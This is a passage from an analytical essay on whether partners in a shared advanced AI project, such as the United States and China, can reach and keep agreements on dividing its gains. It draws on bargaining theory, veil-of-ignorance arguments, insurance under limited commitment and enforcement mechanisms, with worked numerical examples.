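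The danger returns if A can build the weapon in secret. If B suspects nothing, A can take its 80 percent this year, reveal the weapon next year and take 95 percent from then on. That is worth 9.35, so A is tempted to build whenever the weapon costs less than 1.35. B can work this out too. If A's offers reveal nothing about whether it is building, and B puts the chance that it is above about 59 percent, B will attack even if A offers it the whole of this year's prize. If B's estimate is 60 percent and accurate, there is a 40 percent chance that it attacks an opponent that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that states may strike without conclusive evidence that a rival is arming. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was partly a response to suspected weapons programmes, and the invaders found no stockpiles.

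Preventive war over a gain in power that A chooses to make therefore requires uncertainty about what A is doing now, not about who would win a fight. Gains that A doesn't choose, such as growth in its population or economy, are different because B can observe them perfectly and still have no decision to deter.

Making every investment visible may be difficult because the parties may not want it. Meirowitz and Sartori, in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study two states that begin with no private information and then choose how much to invest in their armed forces. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Partners who start a joint AI project without secrets could develop them in the same way.

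Several AI proposals and studies apply preventive logic to races between separate projects. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to deny a rival the advantages of AGI. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess "mutually assured AI malfunction", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's term for a system in which states deter one another by threatening sabotage. That threat would deter a state from seeking dominance only if its rivals noticed the attempt in time.

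### Which case does a shared AI resemble?

The AI system itself looks most like the visible choice that Debs and Monteiro describe. Its builders decide together what to train and release, and they can watch the work. A partner who thinks the next model would make another partner too strong can object before anyone trains it, and may be able to halt the data centres without starting a war. Deterrence should therefore be easier than in a race, where a rival must detect and sabotage a distant project.

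A kill switch that lets partners stop the project at little loss protects a partner against a choice that another might make, but it also makes everyone quicker to leave over a gain in power that nobody chose. If B loses 1 instead of 3 by breaking up, the chance of winning at which B abandons the agreement falls from 58.9 percent to about 56.7 percent.

Much of the gain from a shared AI could be unchosen in this way. If one country benefits more because it has more factories, its partners can't easily ask it to have fewer. The gain might also be too small to matter for war, because Fearon himself doubts that AI would let any state conquer a nuclear-armed one. But the partners could still break up over money and influence, since a split would do them far less harm than a nuclear war.

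Each partner chooses what to do with the AI at home, and the others may not see what it chooses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian uses of AI are so closely integrated, and often so alike, that telling them apart would mean intruding on states' military and economic secrets. Brundage doubts that anyone could tell what a data centre is being used for from externally visible signals alone. He suggests that inspectors could account for how a country uses most of its computing power and so keep the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", acceptably small. Under a plan like OpenSeek, the partners would need something similar to know what each was doing with its share of the computing power.

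Monitoring also costs money, possibly forever. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which deterring a rival year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Partners in a shared AI could reach the milder conclusion that splitting up would be cheaper than monitoring each other indefinitely.

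In Fearon's model, another remedy is for the declining party to bind itself. If B could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, A would gain no concessions from its extra strength, and B would have no need to attack now. Partners could try to do this with a system that automatically shut down the AI if anyone demanded new terms. The partner that had grown stronger would have to be unable to interfere with the system, and a false alarm could destroy the project.

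A partner that expects to gain power could also pay in advance. When A's chance of winning will rise to 65 percent, B can get 2 by fighting and at most 1.45 by waiting, so the deal falls 0.55 short. A would willingly pay that much, since it would collect 95 percent of the prize every year after the rise. But in Fearon's model, A has only this year's prize to give this year. A real government or company could use its savings or borrow against its expected gains, provided that B could put the money where A could not later take it back and that both knew which of them should pay.

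## Is agreement easier to reach when nobody knows who will gain?

Partners who don't know which of them will gain power can't tell who should pay the others in advance. But each has a reason to ask for protection in case it loses and to offer the others the same protection in return. Several theories of politics and morality build on the idea that people can agree on terms more easily when they don't know their own future position.

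### Choosing rules without knowing your place

John Harsanyi, the economist whose view of probability Fearon borrowed, used ignorance to separate moral judgments from selfish ones. A rich man who prefers capitalism because it makes him rich is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgment if he compares capitalism with socialism as though he had the same chance of being anyone in society. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) argues that a rational person in this position would maximise expected utility, weighting each outcome's value to them by its probability. With a 1/n chance of being each of the n people in a society, that person would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility.

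John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and his veil hides more. The parties to his agreement know general facts about psychology, economics and other sciences, but they don't know their own wealth, their talents or even what they value in life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains. They also don't assign odds to ending up in any position, because Rawls objected to using probabilities that no evidence supports. Instead they follow the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst possible outcome, so they choose the institutions that do most for the worst-off person.

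Harsanyi thought this rule absurd. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. He also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you pick, you are acting as if that result were at least as likely as the other.

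Both men describe thought experiments in which people set aside what they know about their place in society. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describes real uncertainty. People who are choosing a constitution can't tell who will win or lose in the long series of decisions that will follow. James Buchanan called this condition a "veil of uncertainty", according to The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017). Each person expects to be sometimes on the winning side and sometimes on the losing side, so none of them gains by proposing rules that favour one group. They are therefore more likely to agree on general rules than on the later decisions.

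A small example shows how these theories differ. Suppose two principals must choose a charter for a shared AI. An open charter lets each keep whatever the AI brings it, which will be worth 80 to one and 20 to the other. A restrictive charter wastes some of the benefit but gives each 45. If each has an even chance of being favoured, the open charter is worth 50 on average, so Harsanyi's parties would choose it, as would Buchanan and Tullock's. Rawls's parties would choose the restrictive charter, because its worst outcome is 45 instead of 20. In either case, the two principals agree. If they knew which of them the AI would favour, the favoured principal would want the open charter and the other would want the restrictive charter.

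The two principals would disagree in much the same way if they were only partly uncertain about which of them would be favoured. A principal with a 90 percent chance of being favoured expects 74 from the open charter, while its partner expects 26. Both prefer the open charter only if each has at least about a 42 percent chance of being favoured. Buchanan and Tullock accept a similar limit, saying that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting groups, one of which clearly has the advantage when the constitution is written.

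Their argument also relies on a long series of decisions, so that good and bad luck can roughly even out. A shared AI might produce many small gains, some for one partner and some for another. But if one partner gained a decisive strategic advantage, the series would end, and the loser could not count on later decisions to make up the loss.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that everyone must consent to the constitution, but they would not require unanimity for every later decision. When a decision needs everyone's consent, each person can hold out for most of the benefit. A rational member therefore weighs the harm that others could do by outvoting it against the time and effort of long bargaining, and wants more members to consent to decisions that could take away important rights. A project with nine founders can require less than unanimity, which is not possible with only two principals. The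 two-thirds majorities that Forethought's draft treaty requires for major decisions fit this reasoning.

### The case for an early deal

Even parties that care only about their own share may want to insure each other against losing. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's paper on agreements under uncertainty, gives an example. Two parties each have an even chance of getting 100 units of resources while the other gets 25. Both are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. If utility is the square root of resources, the gamble gives each an average utility of 7.5, the same as having 56.25 units for certain. If they agree to share equally whatever happens, each gets 62.5 units for certain.

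The gain is much larger when the loser stands to lose nearly everything. In Moorhouse's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will win a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. A deal would let them divide the 10,000 units instead. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so it values going from 10 units to 100 as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Both believe the United States would win with probability p.

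The logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so without a deal the expected utility of the United States is 4p and that of China is 4(1 − p). To find the certain amount that each would consider just as good as its gamble, reverse the logarithm. For the United States this amount is 10^(4p) units, and for China it is 10^(4(1 − p)). Subtracting both amounts from the 10,000 units leaves the surplus:

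S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| Chance that the United States wins | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

At even odds, each power would accept as little as 1 percent of the resources, so they could agree on almost any division. Both prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as the United States' chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent. If its chance is 99 percent, some deals are still possible, but the United States would accept no less than 91 percent of the resources.

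Moorhouse suggests that if both sides maximise expected utility, as Harsanyi's parties do, then the more evenly they share the uncertainty, the more closely their agreement will resemble one that maximises everyone's welfare. Once the winner is known, the terms depend more on what each side could get by refusing. In his model, the odds affect the terms less than one might expect, because the side that is ahead also has something to fear. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning and the two powers split the gains from agreement equally, the United States gets 6,989 units in total and China gets 3,011.

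MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say that states value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. They apply the idea within countries too. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who discover that AI could give them great power will have less reason to agree.

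Both works are about rivals who would otherwise race. The numbers probably overstate the surplus for a shared AI, because a partner that leaves a joint project may keep much more than one unit in 10,000. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser got 1,000, each power would value an even gamble at 3,000, and the surplus would be 4,000 instead of 9,800.

### What is lost by waiting

The surplus can grow or shrink as the powers learn more about who is likely to win, but Moorhouse shows that on average it can only shrink. If both expected their estimate of p to rise tomorrow, they would already have raised it today, so good and bad news for each side must balance on average.

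Suppose the American chance is 80 percent, and the next piece of news is equally likely to move it to 70 or 90 percent. The surplus is 8,409 units before the news. Afterwards it is either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685. The fall is larger than the rise because the least the United States would accept grows tenfold each time its chance of winning increases by 25 percentage points. In mathematical terms, the surplus is a concave function of p, since its second derivative,

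S″(p) = −16(ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))],

is always negative. By a rule called Jensen's inequality, spreading p out around the same average then lowers the expected surplus.

In Moorhouse's model, delay on average benefits the leader and hurts the side that is behind, even though that side's luck might turn. Suppose the two powers will split the surplus equally whenever they sign. If they sign at 80 percent, China gets 4,211 units. If they wait for the news, it gets either 4,692 or 3,011, an average of 3,852. The United States gets 5,789 if they sign now and an average of 6,148 if they wait. Waiting raises what each side can expect on average without a deal, but China's expected amount rises very little, while its half of the surplus falls by hundreds of units.

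China can solve this problem by offering the United States a larger share if it signs today. Because the United States is risk-averse, it values the uncertain share it would get after the news at about 6,091 units, while China values its own at about 3,759. Both would therefore prefer to sign now if the United States got 6,150 units and China got 3,850.

These figures also show that waiting can do much less harm than the fall in the surplus suggests. The expected surplus falls by 724 units, but the powers would still have all 10,000 units to divide after the news. They lose only certainty about the terms, which is worth about 150 units to the two of them together. Delay does serious harm if it might prevent a deal altogether, for instance because one side wins outright before they sign.

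The model also leaves out a benefit of waiting. In it, the two powers learn only who will win, but waiting might also teach them what they want or what their share would be worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many people had little experience of share markets and were struggling with very high inflation, and most sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, which left a small group of insiders with great wealth. Moorhouse considers such hasty agreements the main argument against early deals. He suggests limits on how much anyone can commit, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly misjudged from the start.

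### One AI for both powers

In a comment on Moorhouse's online forum summary of his paper, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a user called OscarD proposed that the United States and China build a joint "consensus" superintelligence instead of dividing future resources between them. Each country would have some influence in the system's "moral parliament", a way of making decisions in which different moral views get votes. OscarD worried that two separate powers expanding into space might threaten or fight each other, or waste resources competing, and thought a single system could compromise between moral views more easily than two could.

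OscarD preferred a version in which the two countries agree on some basic moral principles, or on a process of reflection, and jointly design the system's moral education using both Western and Chinese texts. The system would then act on its own judgment. Each government presumably believes that its own values are right, so each could expect the system to eventually adopt them. This version is attractive partly because the two governments expect different outcomes, whereas Moorhouse's deals work even when both sides hold identical beliefs.

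OscarD argued that a consensus AI would also solve the enforcement problem, since the powers might need to build something like it anyway to enforce any other deal. This assumes the powers can agree on the AI's design and trust each other not to tamper with it. OscarD admitted that the proposal is far outside what governments would currently consider, but thought it not much less feasible than dividing resources.

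Another commenter, Michael Dickens, objected that if the two countries could cooperate this closely, they should first agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt asked whether the parties needed to fix an exchange in advance, and suggested they could instead agree on general principles and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. That would make the deal more like a constitution, the kind of agreement that Buchanan and Tullock thought uncertainty helps most. But it would protect the loser only if the later interpreters were independent of the winner.

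### Parties that don't mind risk

The value of insurance depends on how the parties feel about risk. Suppose both powers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount they will get. At even odds, each values the gamble at about 5,000 units. If the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning, it values the gamble at about 9,000 and China values it at about 1,000. Whatever the odds, the two amounts add up to 10,001, one unit more than a deal would divide, so a deal no longer offers a surplus.

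A deal would then benefit both sides only if it avoided some other loss. If each side would lose 500 units in a struggle, the surplus from a deal would be about 1,000 whatever the odds, just as it was always $40 in Fearon's example. Uncertainty would therefore not change the surplus. Cooperation might also produce more than the rivals could produce separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that states should care less about their exact share if working together makes it more likely that the world reaches great abundance safely.

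If only one side is risk-neutral, it can sell insurance to the other. In one of Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if times are good and 10 if times are bad, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie is risk-neutral and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units if times are good, and Annie promises Bob 8 if times are bad. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his gamble rises from 31.6 to 35.5. In the contest for 10,000 units, if one power were risk-neutral and the other had logarithmic utility, a surplus of about 4,900 would remain at even odds.

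Some governments might even prefer the gamble. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who pays $5 for a one in a thousand chance of winning $1,000. In his view, this person may want the large sum very badly, and is not necessarily fond of gambling. A government might want dominance in the same way, for ideological reasons or because it would not feel safe with anything less. If doubling its resources made it four times as well off, it would value an even chance of winning 10,000 units as much as a guaranteed 7,071 or so. Two governments like this could never agree on how to divide the 10,000 units, because each would want at least that much.

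It is hard to know which of these descriptions fits a real government. Logarithmic utility is a strong assumption, because it implies that a state would trade an even chance of controlling 10,000 units for a guaranteed 1 percent of them. But the case for a deal requires only that losing nearly everything would hurt a state more than winning nearly everything would help it.

### A reform that most people would gain from

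Uncertainty about who will gain can also prevent agreement, even among people who don't mind risk. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, imagine a country voting on a reform such as freer trade. The reform will help one sector, where 40 percent of people work, and hurt the other, where 60 percent work. A third of the people in the second sector, or 20 percent of the population, will be able to move to the first and gain as well. Each winner will gain 0.2, and each loser will lose 0.2.

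Sixty percent of people gain and 40 percent lose, so the average gain is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.04. If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 percent to 40. But people in the second sector don't know which of them can move. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. They all vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 percent to 40.

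Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. In a second example, 10 percent of people work in the sector that will benefit, and another 20 percent will be able to move there. These 30 percent will each gain 0.3, and the remaining 70 percent will each lose 0.067. Someone in the larger sector expects to gain about 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform, although most people will lose from it.

Voters who adopt a reform that hurts most of them find out and can repeal it, but if they reject one that would have helped most of them, they learn nothing new and go on rejecting it. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo. They think it helps explain why business owners in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed opening up trade when authoritarian governments did it, but later became the policy's strongest defenders. Antonio Ciccone, in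 a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), replied that reforms may last longer than their argument suggests, because people move into the activities that benefit from a reform and then vote to keep it.

A joint AI project with many members could have the same problem. Suppose ten countries are voting on one. Four are sure to gain because they have the factories and engineers. Of the other six, two will gain and four will lose, but nobody can tell which. With Fernandez and Rodrik's numbers, those six vote no and the project fails, although six of the ten countries would have gained.

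The six vote no because the ten countries are not equally uncertain. The other four know that they will gain. If every country were equally likely to end up in any of the ten positions, each would expect to gain 0.04, and all would vote yes. Harsanyi's result is therefore compatible with Fernandez and Rodrik's.

The voting rule also matters, because the result depends on how many countries are in favour and not on how much each stands to gain. The four sure winners could change the result by paying the other six. If each winner gave up 0.1, half of its gain, the six would receive about 0.067 each, which exactly covers their expected loss. A slightly larger payment would leave all ten better off. Fernandez and Rodrik agree that every efficient reform would pass if there were a costless way of turning the strength of people's preferences into results. But they warn that the majority that gained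 might later refuse to pay. Two principals bargaining directly can propose a payment more easily than voters can, so shared ignorance is more likely to help them than to help a large membership that decides by majority vote.

### When the shared AI is the gamble

Fernandez and Rodrik's voters can avoid the uncertainty by keeping things as they are. Moorhouse's two powers have no such safe choice, because without a deal one of them will end up with almost nothing. Risk aversion therefore makes the powers keener to agree, but would make the voters more cautious about reform. A shared AI could resemble either case, because a contract to build one may not specify how to divide the benefits.

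Suppose that a joint project will give one partner 100 units and the other 25, that each is equally likely to get the larger share, and that each could safely get 60 by working alone. If utility is again the square root of resources, the project is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 56.25 units. Both would turn it down, even though together they would have 125 units instead of 120. If the contract required them to share the benefits equally, each would get 62.5, and both would sign.

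But working alone may not be safe. If it led to a race that left the winner with 110 units and the loser with 10, each would value the race at about 47 units. Both would then prefer the joint project even without a promise to share, although a promise would make them better off still.

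## Will an agreement made in ignorance be kept once the gains are known?

In the contest for 10,000 units, the United States and China would both gain by agreeing in advance to take 5,000 each. Suppose they sign and the United States then wins. To keep the agreement, it would have to give up 5,000 units for nothing in return, because the agreement insured it against a defeat that can no longer happen. China would face the same temptation to break the agreement if it won.

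A homeowner whose house didn't burn down this year might want the premium back, but the insurer already has the money and the courts would uphold the policy. No court can force a great power to keep an agreement. Forethought adds that sanctions and a damaged reputation would matter little to a power that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word.

In this version of the commitment problem, neither party knows at signing which of them will need protection from a broken promise. Both therefore have a selfish reason to set up strong enforcement before they find out.

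### Terms that the unlucky can accept

Rawls worried about whether people would keep an agreement they had made behind a veil of ignorance, a problem he called the strains of commitment. His parties can't reopen their choice after learning their places in society. *Strains of commitment* (2015), a reference entry on the problem, describes them as permanently consigning the people they represent to one scheme of cooperation. Each party therefore has to ask whether it could keep the agreement if its place turned out to be bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls rules out agreeing in bad faith and wants the parties to choose principles they could willingly endorse, not just grudgingly put up with.

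Rawls used this argument against utilitarianism. A society that maximises average welfare may ask its worst-off members to sacrifice their prospects so that better-off people can have even more, and he thought hardly anyone could do this without resentment. The open charter for a shared AI, which gives one principal 80 and the other 20, has the same weakness. The principal with 20 may stop supporting a project that gives its partner four times as much.

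A shared AI can also give the winner a reason to leave the agreement. If the charter requires the principals to share their gains, the one that the AI has made stronger will want to leave, and it's probably the one that would lose least by leaving. Rawls could largely set this danger aside because he assumed that people have a sense of justice and want to comply with fair terms. A treaty between rival governments would need a firmer basis for compliance.

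The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, thinks Rawls should have taken the strains of commitment much further. He rejects Rawls and Harsanyi's assumption that a hypothetical deal behind a veil of ignorance commits anyone to anything. In his view, if no outside authority enforces the deal, people will cheat on the procedure for finding fair terms whenever they can, so the only procedures that survive are those that give nobody a reason to cheat.

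Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) applies this to a lottery. Suppose two people toss a coin for the better place in an unequal arrangement. The loser can point out that a second toss would be just as fair as the first and would offer a new chance of winning. If nothing prevents the loser from demanding another toss, the first doesn't settle who gets the better place. Only terms that make both places equally good will stop the demands.

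Under the open charter, a principal left with 20 would ask for a new draw, which would give it 50 on average. Under the restrictive charter, each gets 45, so neither has a bad outcome to escape. Both would prefer the lottery if its result were binding, so without enforcement each loses 5 units on average. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, gives the general result that bargaining behind the veil leads to utilitarian terms if an outside agency enforces them, and otherwise to egalitarian terms similar to those Rawls defended. Egalitarian shares can be unequal in Binmore's version, because each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to a weight that reflects how the society judges that person's need, effort or status.

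This argument assumes that the loser has the power to reopen the question. Two people dividing up the housework have that power, since either can refuse to cooperate. A partner in a shared AI project also has it, as long as that partner can still halt the data centres. But if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, it could ignore its rival's demands for a new draw. Without enforcement, the outcome would then be far less equal than the terms the two countries had signed.

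Binmore's theory gives further reasons not to expect much equality between great powers. He holds that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and does not replace it. He also expects the weights to change over time until fair terms match those people would reach by bargaining openly with whatever power they had. And he says the human sense of fairness did not evolve for problems on the scale of a nation state, although he hopes people might learn to apply it to large political compromises.

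### How much a winner can promise

Economists state the problem more exactly as insurance under limited commitment. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, 1988) models a firm that insures a worker against changes in the market wage. The worker is tempted to leave when the market wage rises above the contract wage, and the firm is tempted to end the contract when it falls below. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Narayana Kocherlakota, 1996) models two people with uncertain incomes who insure each other but can each walk away. In both models, people keep a promise only if breaking it would leave them no better off, so the most a lucky party can credibly promise to pay is what it would lose by refusing.

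Suppose that the winner of the 10,000 units would lose 100 of them by breaking the agreement, perhaps because other countries would stop trading with it. It will pay up to 100 units to avoid that loss. The two powers can then agree that whoever wins will leave the other with about 100 units instead of 1. At even odds, the expected utility of each is

½ × log₁₀(9,900) + ½ × log₁₀(100) ≈ 3.0.

Without any agreement it is 2.0, and with a fully enforced equal split it is 3.7.

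| Cost to the winner of breaking the deal | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Expected utility of each power | Guaranteed amount worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 2.5 | 316 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 3.0 | 995 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 5,000 |

A penalty worth 1 percent of the prize thus brings almost three fifths of the gain in expected utility that full enforcement would. This result depends heavily on the assumption that utility is logarithmic. If utility were the square root of resources, the same penalty would bring only about a fifth of the gain from full enforcement.

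A power can also accept a small promise when it is nearly sure of winning, though it would then refuse an equal split. A promise to leave the loser with 100 units takes only 1 percent of the winner's resources and gives the loser a hundred times what it would otherwise have. Both powers prefer this deal to the gamble unless one of them has more than about a 99.8 percent chance of winning. Weak enforcement therefore limits how much the parties can insure, but they can still agree when their chances are very unequal.

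### Insurance that runs for years

Someone who breaks a promise can lose the other party's future help. Binmore describes vampire bats, which die if they find no blood for several nights in a row. A hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which is much more likely to share if the beggar has helped it before, so a bat that refuses to share risks going hungry later. This works without an outside authority, but the bats have to meet repeatedly and remember who helped. Binmore notes that human foragers who share food equally will secretly hoard it if they think they won't be caught.

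Moorhouse's smaller example, in which one party gets 100 units and the other 25, shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the two face this gamble every year, and anyone who refuses to share loses the insurance for good. Under equal sharing, the lucky party gives up 37.5 units this year, which lowers its utility (the square root of its resources) from 10 to 7.9. In return, its average utility in every later year is 7.9 instead of 7.5. It will share equally if it values next year's utility at more than about 84 percent of this year's. If it values next year's at only 70 percent, it will hand over at most about 6 units under a rule that stays the same every year.

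Kocherlakota found that people who care enough about the future can insure each other completely, while less patient people can do so only in part, so their living standards still rise and fall with their luck. A shared AI that produced many modest gains might sustain a good deal of sharing in this way. But a partner that had won a decisive strategic advantage would no longer need insurance, so the threat of losing it would not make that partner keep sharing.

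Thomas and Worrall found that the best contract of this kind changes its terms as little as possible. The wage stays fixed until one side would rather leave, then moves just far enough to persuade that side to stay. Under such a contract, the two powers would keep an equal split until one of them preferred the gamble. If news raised the American chance of winning to 95 percent, the United States' share would rise from 5,000 units to 6,310, the least it would accept to stay. If the odds later returned to even, it would keep the larger share, because China would still prefer its smaller share to the gamble.

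Adjusting the terms could save an agreement that would collapse if its terms were fixed. But if the news continued to favour the United States, China would have to keep offering more. Once the United States was certain to win, it would stay only if it could keep everything except an amount equal to the penalty for leaving. With a penalty of 100 units, China would get 100. The agreement would survive, but it would no longer give the loser much insurance.

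### Promises by a country that may become much stronger

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper is about a country that develops AI separately from its rivals, and its aim is to avoid a preventive war. Partners in a shared AI would need similar assurances from each other, but they could inspect the system more easily and would have a say in how it worked.

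In their model, the American government may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. An aggressive government would gain V_D by exploiting its advantage and lose m by breaking its promise not to, so it will keep the promise only if V_D is no larger than m. The insurance models use the same rule, but there breaking the promise means refusing to pay rather than conquest.

Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. Governments have to set up penalties now, when they are relatively poor and depend on each other, but the penalties have to work after one of them has become rich and powerful. In the 10,000-unit example, each power controls only 10 units today. If each handed all 10 to a neutral party, to be forfeited if it broke the agreement, that penalty would be enough to raise expected utility from 2.0 to 2.5. Threats to cut off trade or diplomatic relations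 might grow along with the world economy, but a country that no longer relied on the international system would have less reason to fear them.

Spending money to show good intentions doesn't solve this problem. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it plans to exploit its advantage later. It will therefore pay for any gesture that a restrained government would. In a joint project, a partner that paid for most of the data centres would prove that it wanted the project to succeed but reveal little about what it would do after winning. A payment that the partner gets back only if it keeps its promise works better, because it gives the partner a reason to keep it.

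The other obstacle is that intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Voters can replace a restrained government with an aggressive one, and power may change the people who hold it. Let p be the chance that a government which is now restrained will have become aggressive by the time it can exploit its advantage. Let V_B be what the rival would then lose, and c what it would lose by attacking now. The rival waits only if pV_B is no larger than c, or

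p ≤ c / V_B.

If domination would be five times as bad for the rival as a preventive conflict, the rival will accept at most a 20 percent chance of being dominated before it starts one. Partners with a kill switch would accept less risk, because stopping the project would do them little harm. If domination would be fifty times as bad for them as stopping the project, they would accept at most a 2 percent chance.

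These limits assume that the advantage is certain to come. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, or that the United States would be the one to get it. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can give such an advantage and, if it can, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it. The rival then sees a 25 percent chance of a dominant United States. If domination is five times as bad as conflict, the rival will wait even if it sees an 80 percent chance that a dominant United States would be aggressive. If both doubts disappeared, that limit would fall back to 20 percent.

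Uncertainty can therefore help an agreement last after the parties sign it, because weaker assurances are enough. The assurances may also need to last only until a rival catches up or finds another source of strength. Patell and Guest are much less hopeful about the hardest case, in which rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it against them. They think restraint might become credible then, but only with technical breakthroughs and a great deal of policy work.

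### Shares, equity and pledges

The simplest way to keep an agreement in force once the gains are known is to fix each partner's share at the start as a percentage, which adjusts if the total is larger or smaller than expected. But an equal split of 10,000 units requires the partner that holds the gains to give up 5,000, and it will do that only if it would lose at least as much by refusing. If it would lose only 100 units, the other can count on just 1 percent of the total, even if the treaty sets its share at 50 percent.

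Forethought suggests that the powers could instead keep their shares by growing in step, so that no single payment became large enough to be worth withholding. Each would retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would work only if each could observe the other's strength, if no single violation could be decisive, and if both cared enough about future cooperation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. The weakness of growing in step is that a country might secretly gather the technology for a decisive advantage.

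If countries owned part of each other's AI companies, the payments would be more automatic. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies developing AGI be open to investors worldwide. If China owned half of the leading American laboratory and the United States owned half of the leading Chinese one, each would profit whichever laboratory won. The partners in a shared AI could hold equal stakes in the joint company. A government can just delay a payment it has promised, but to break this arrangement it would have to seize shares openly, which would alarm other investors too.

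However, the value of equity depends on the country where the company is based, and a government with a decisive advantage could nationalise the company or block its dividends. Shares also pay out only what the company earns, so if one partner used the shared AI to make its own factories or armed forces much more productive, the other would own no part of that gain.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies pledge to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large, such as more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. Signing costs very little on average, because most companies don't expect to become that rich. If a company has a 1 percent chance of a windfall, promising to give away 1,000 units of it has an expected cost of 10 units. But if the windfall arrives, the company owes the full 1,000, and it may then have the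 money and influence to get the rules changed. It could also move profits abroad or spend the money before it counted as profit. A pledge to benefit humanity also might not compensate the partner that had lost power.

The law may also be an obstacle. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income they expect from a contract that doesn't yet exist. Private parties could put property they already own into escrow, where a third party would hold it until both had done what they promised. But if AI made the world vastly richer, the property in escrow would be small compared with the sums the parties wanted to share.

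Computer chips might be better collateral than money. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the United States could still use the chips, it could leave them there indefinitely, whereas a government with money in escrow could wait until it got the money back and then break the agreement. The partners in a shared AI could spread its data centres among themselves in the same way. But an aggressive power might take the chips by force, or use them to build what it needed before the host reacted.

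### Review dates and exit clauses

The partners could also sign for a limited period and agree on new terms later. This reduces the risk of a permanent mistake and can make a treaty easier to sign, as it arguably did for the Antarctic Treaty. Forethought imagines a first agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years. But if one partner has become stronger by the review date, the new terms will reflect its strength, so the agreement protects the other partner only until then.

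An approaching review date also gives the partners a reason to race. Suppose the two powers will sign a new agreement at the review and split the surplus equally, as in Moorhouse's model. At even odds, each gets 5,000 units. If one of them raises its chance of winning to 60 percent beforehand, it gets only about 106 units more. But a power that already has an 80 percent chance gains about 1,200 units by raising it to 90 percent. In this model, the partners have little reason to race while they are level, and more once one has a clear lead. The two could also spend heavily only to cancel out each other's efforts. In a joint project, this might mean moving the best engineers and chips back to national laboratories in the years before a review.

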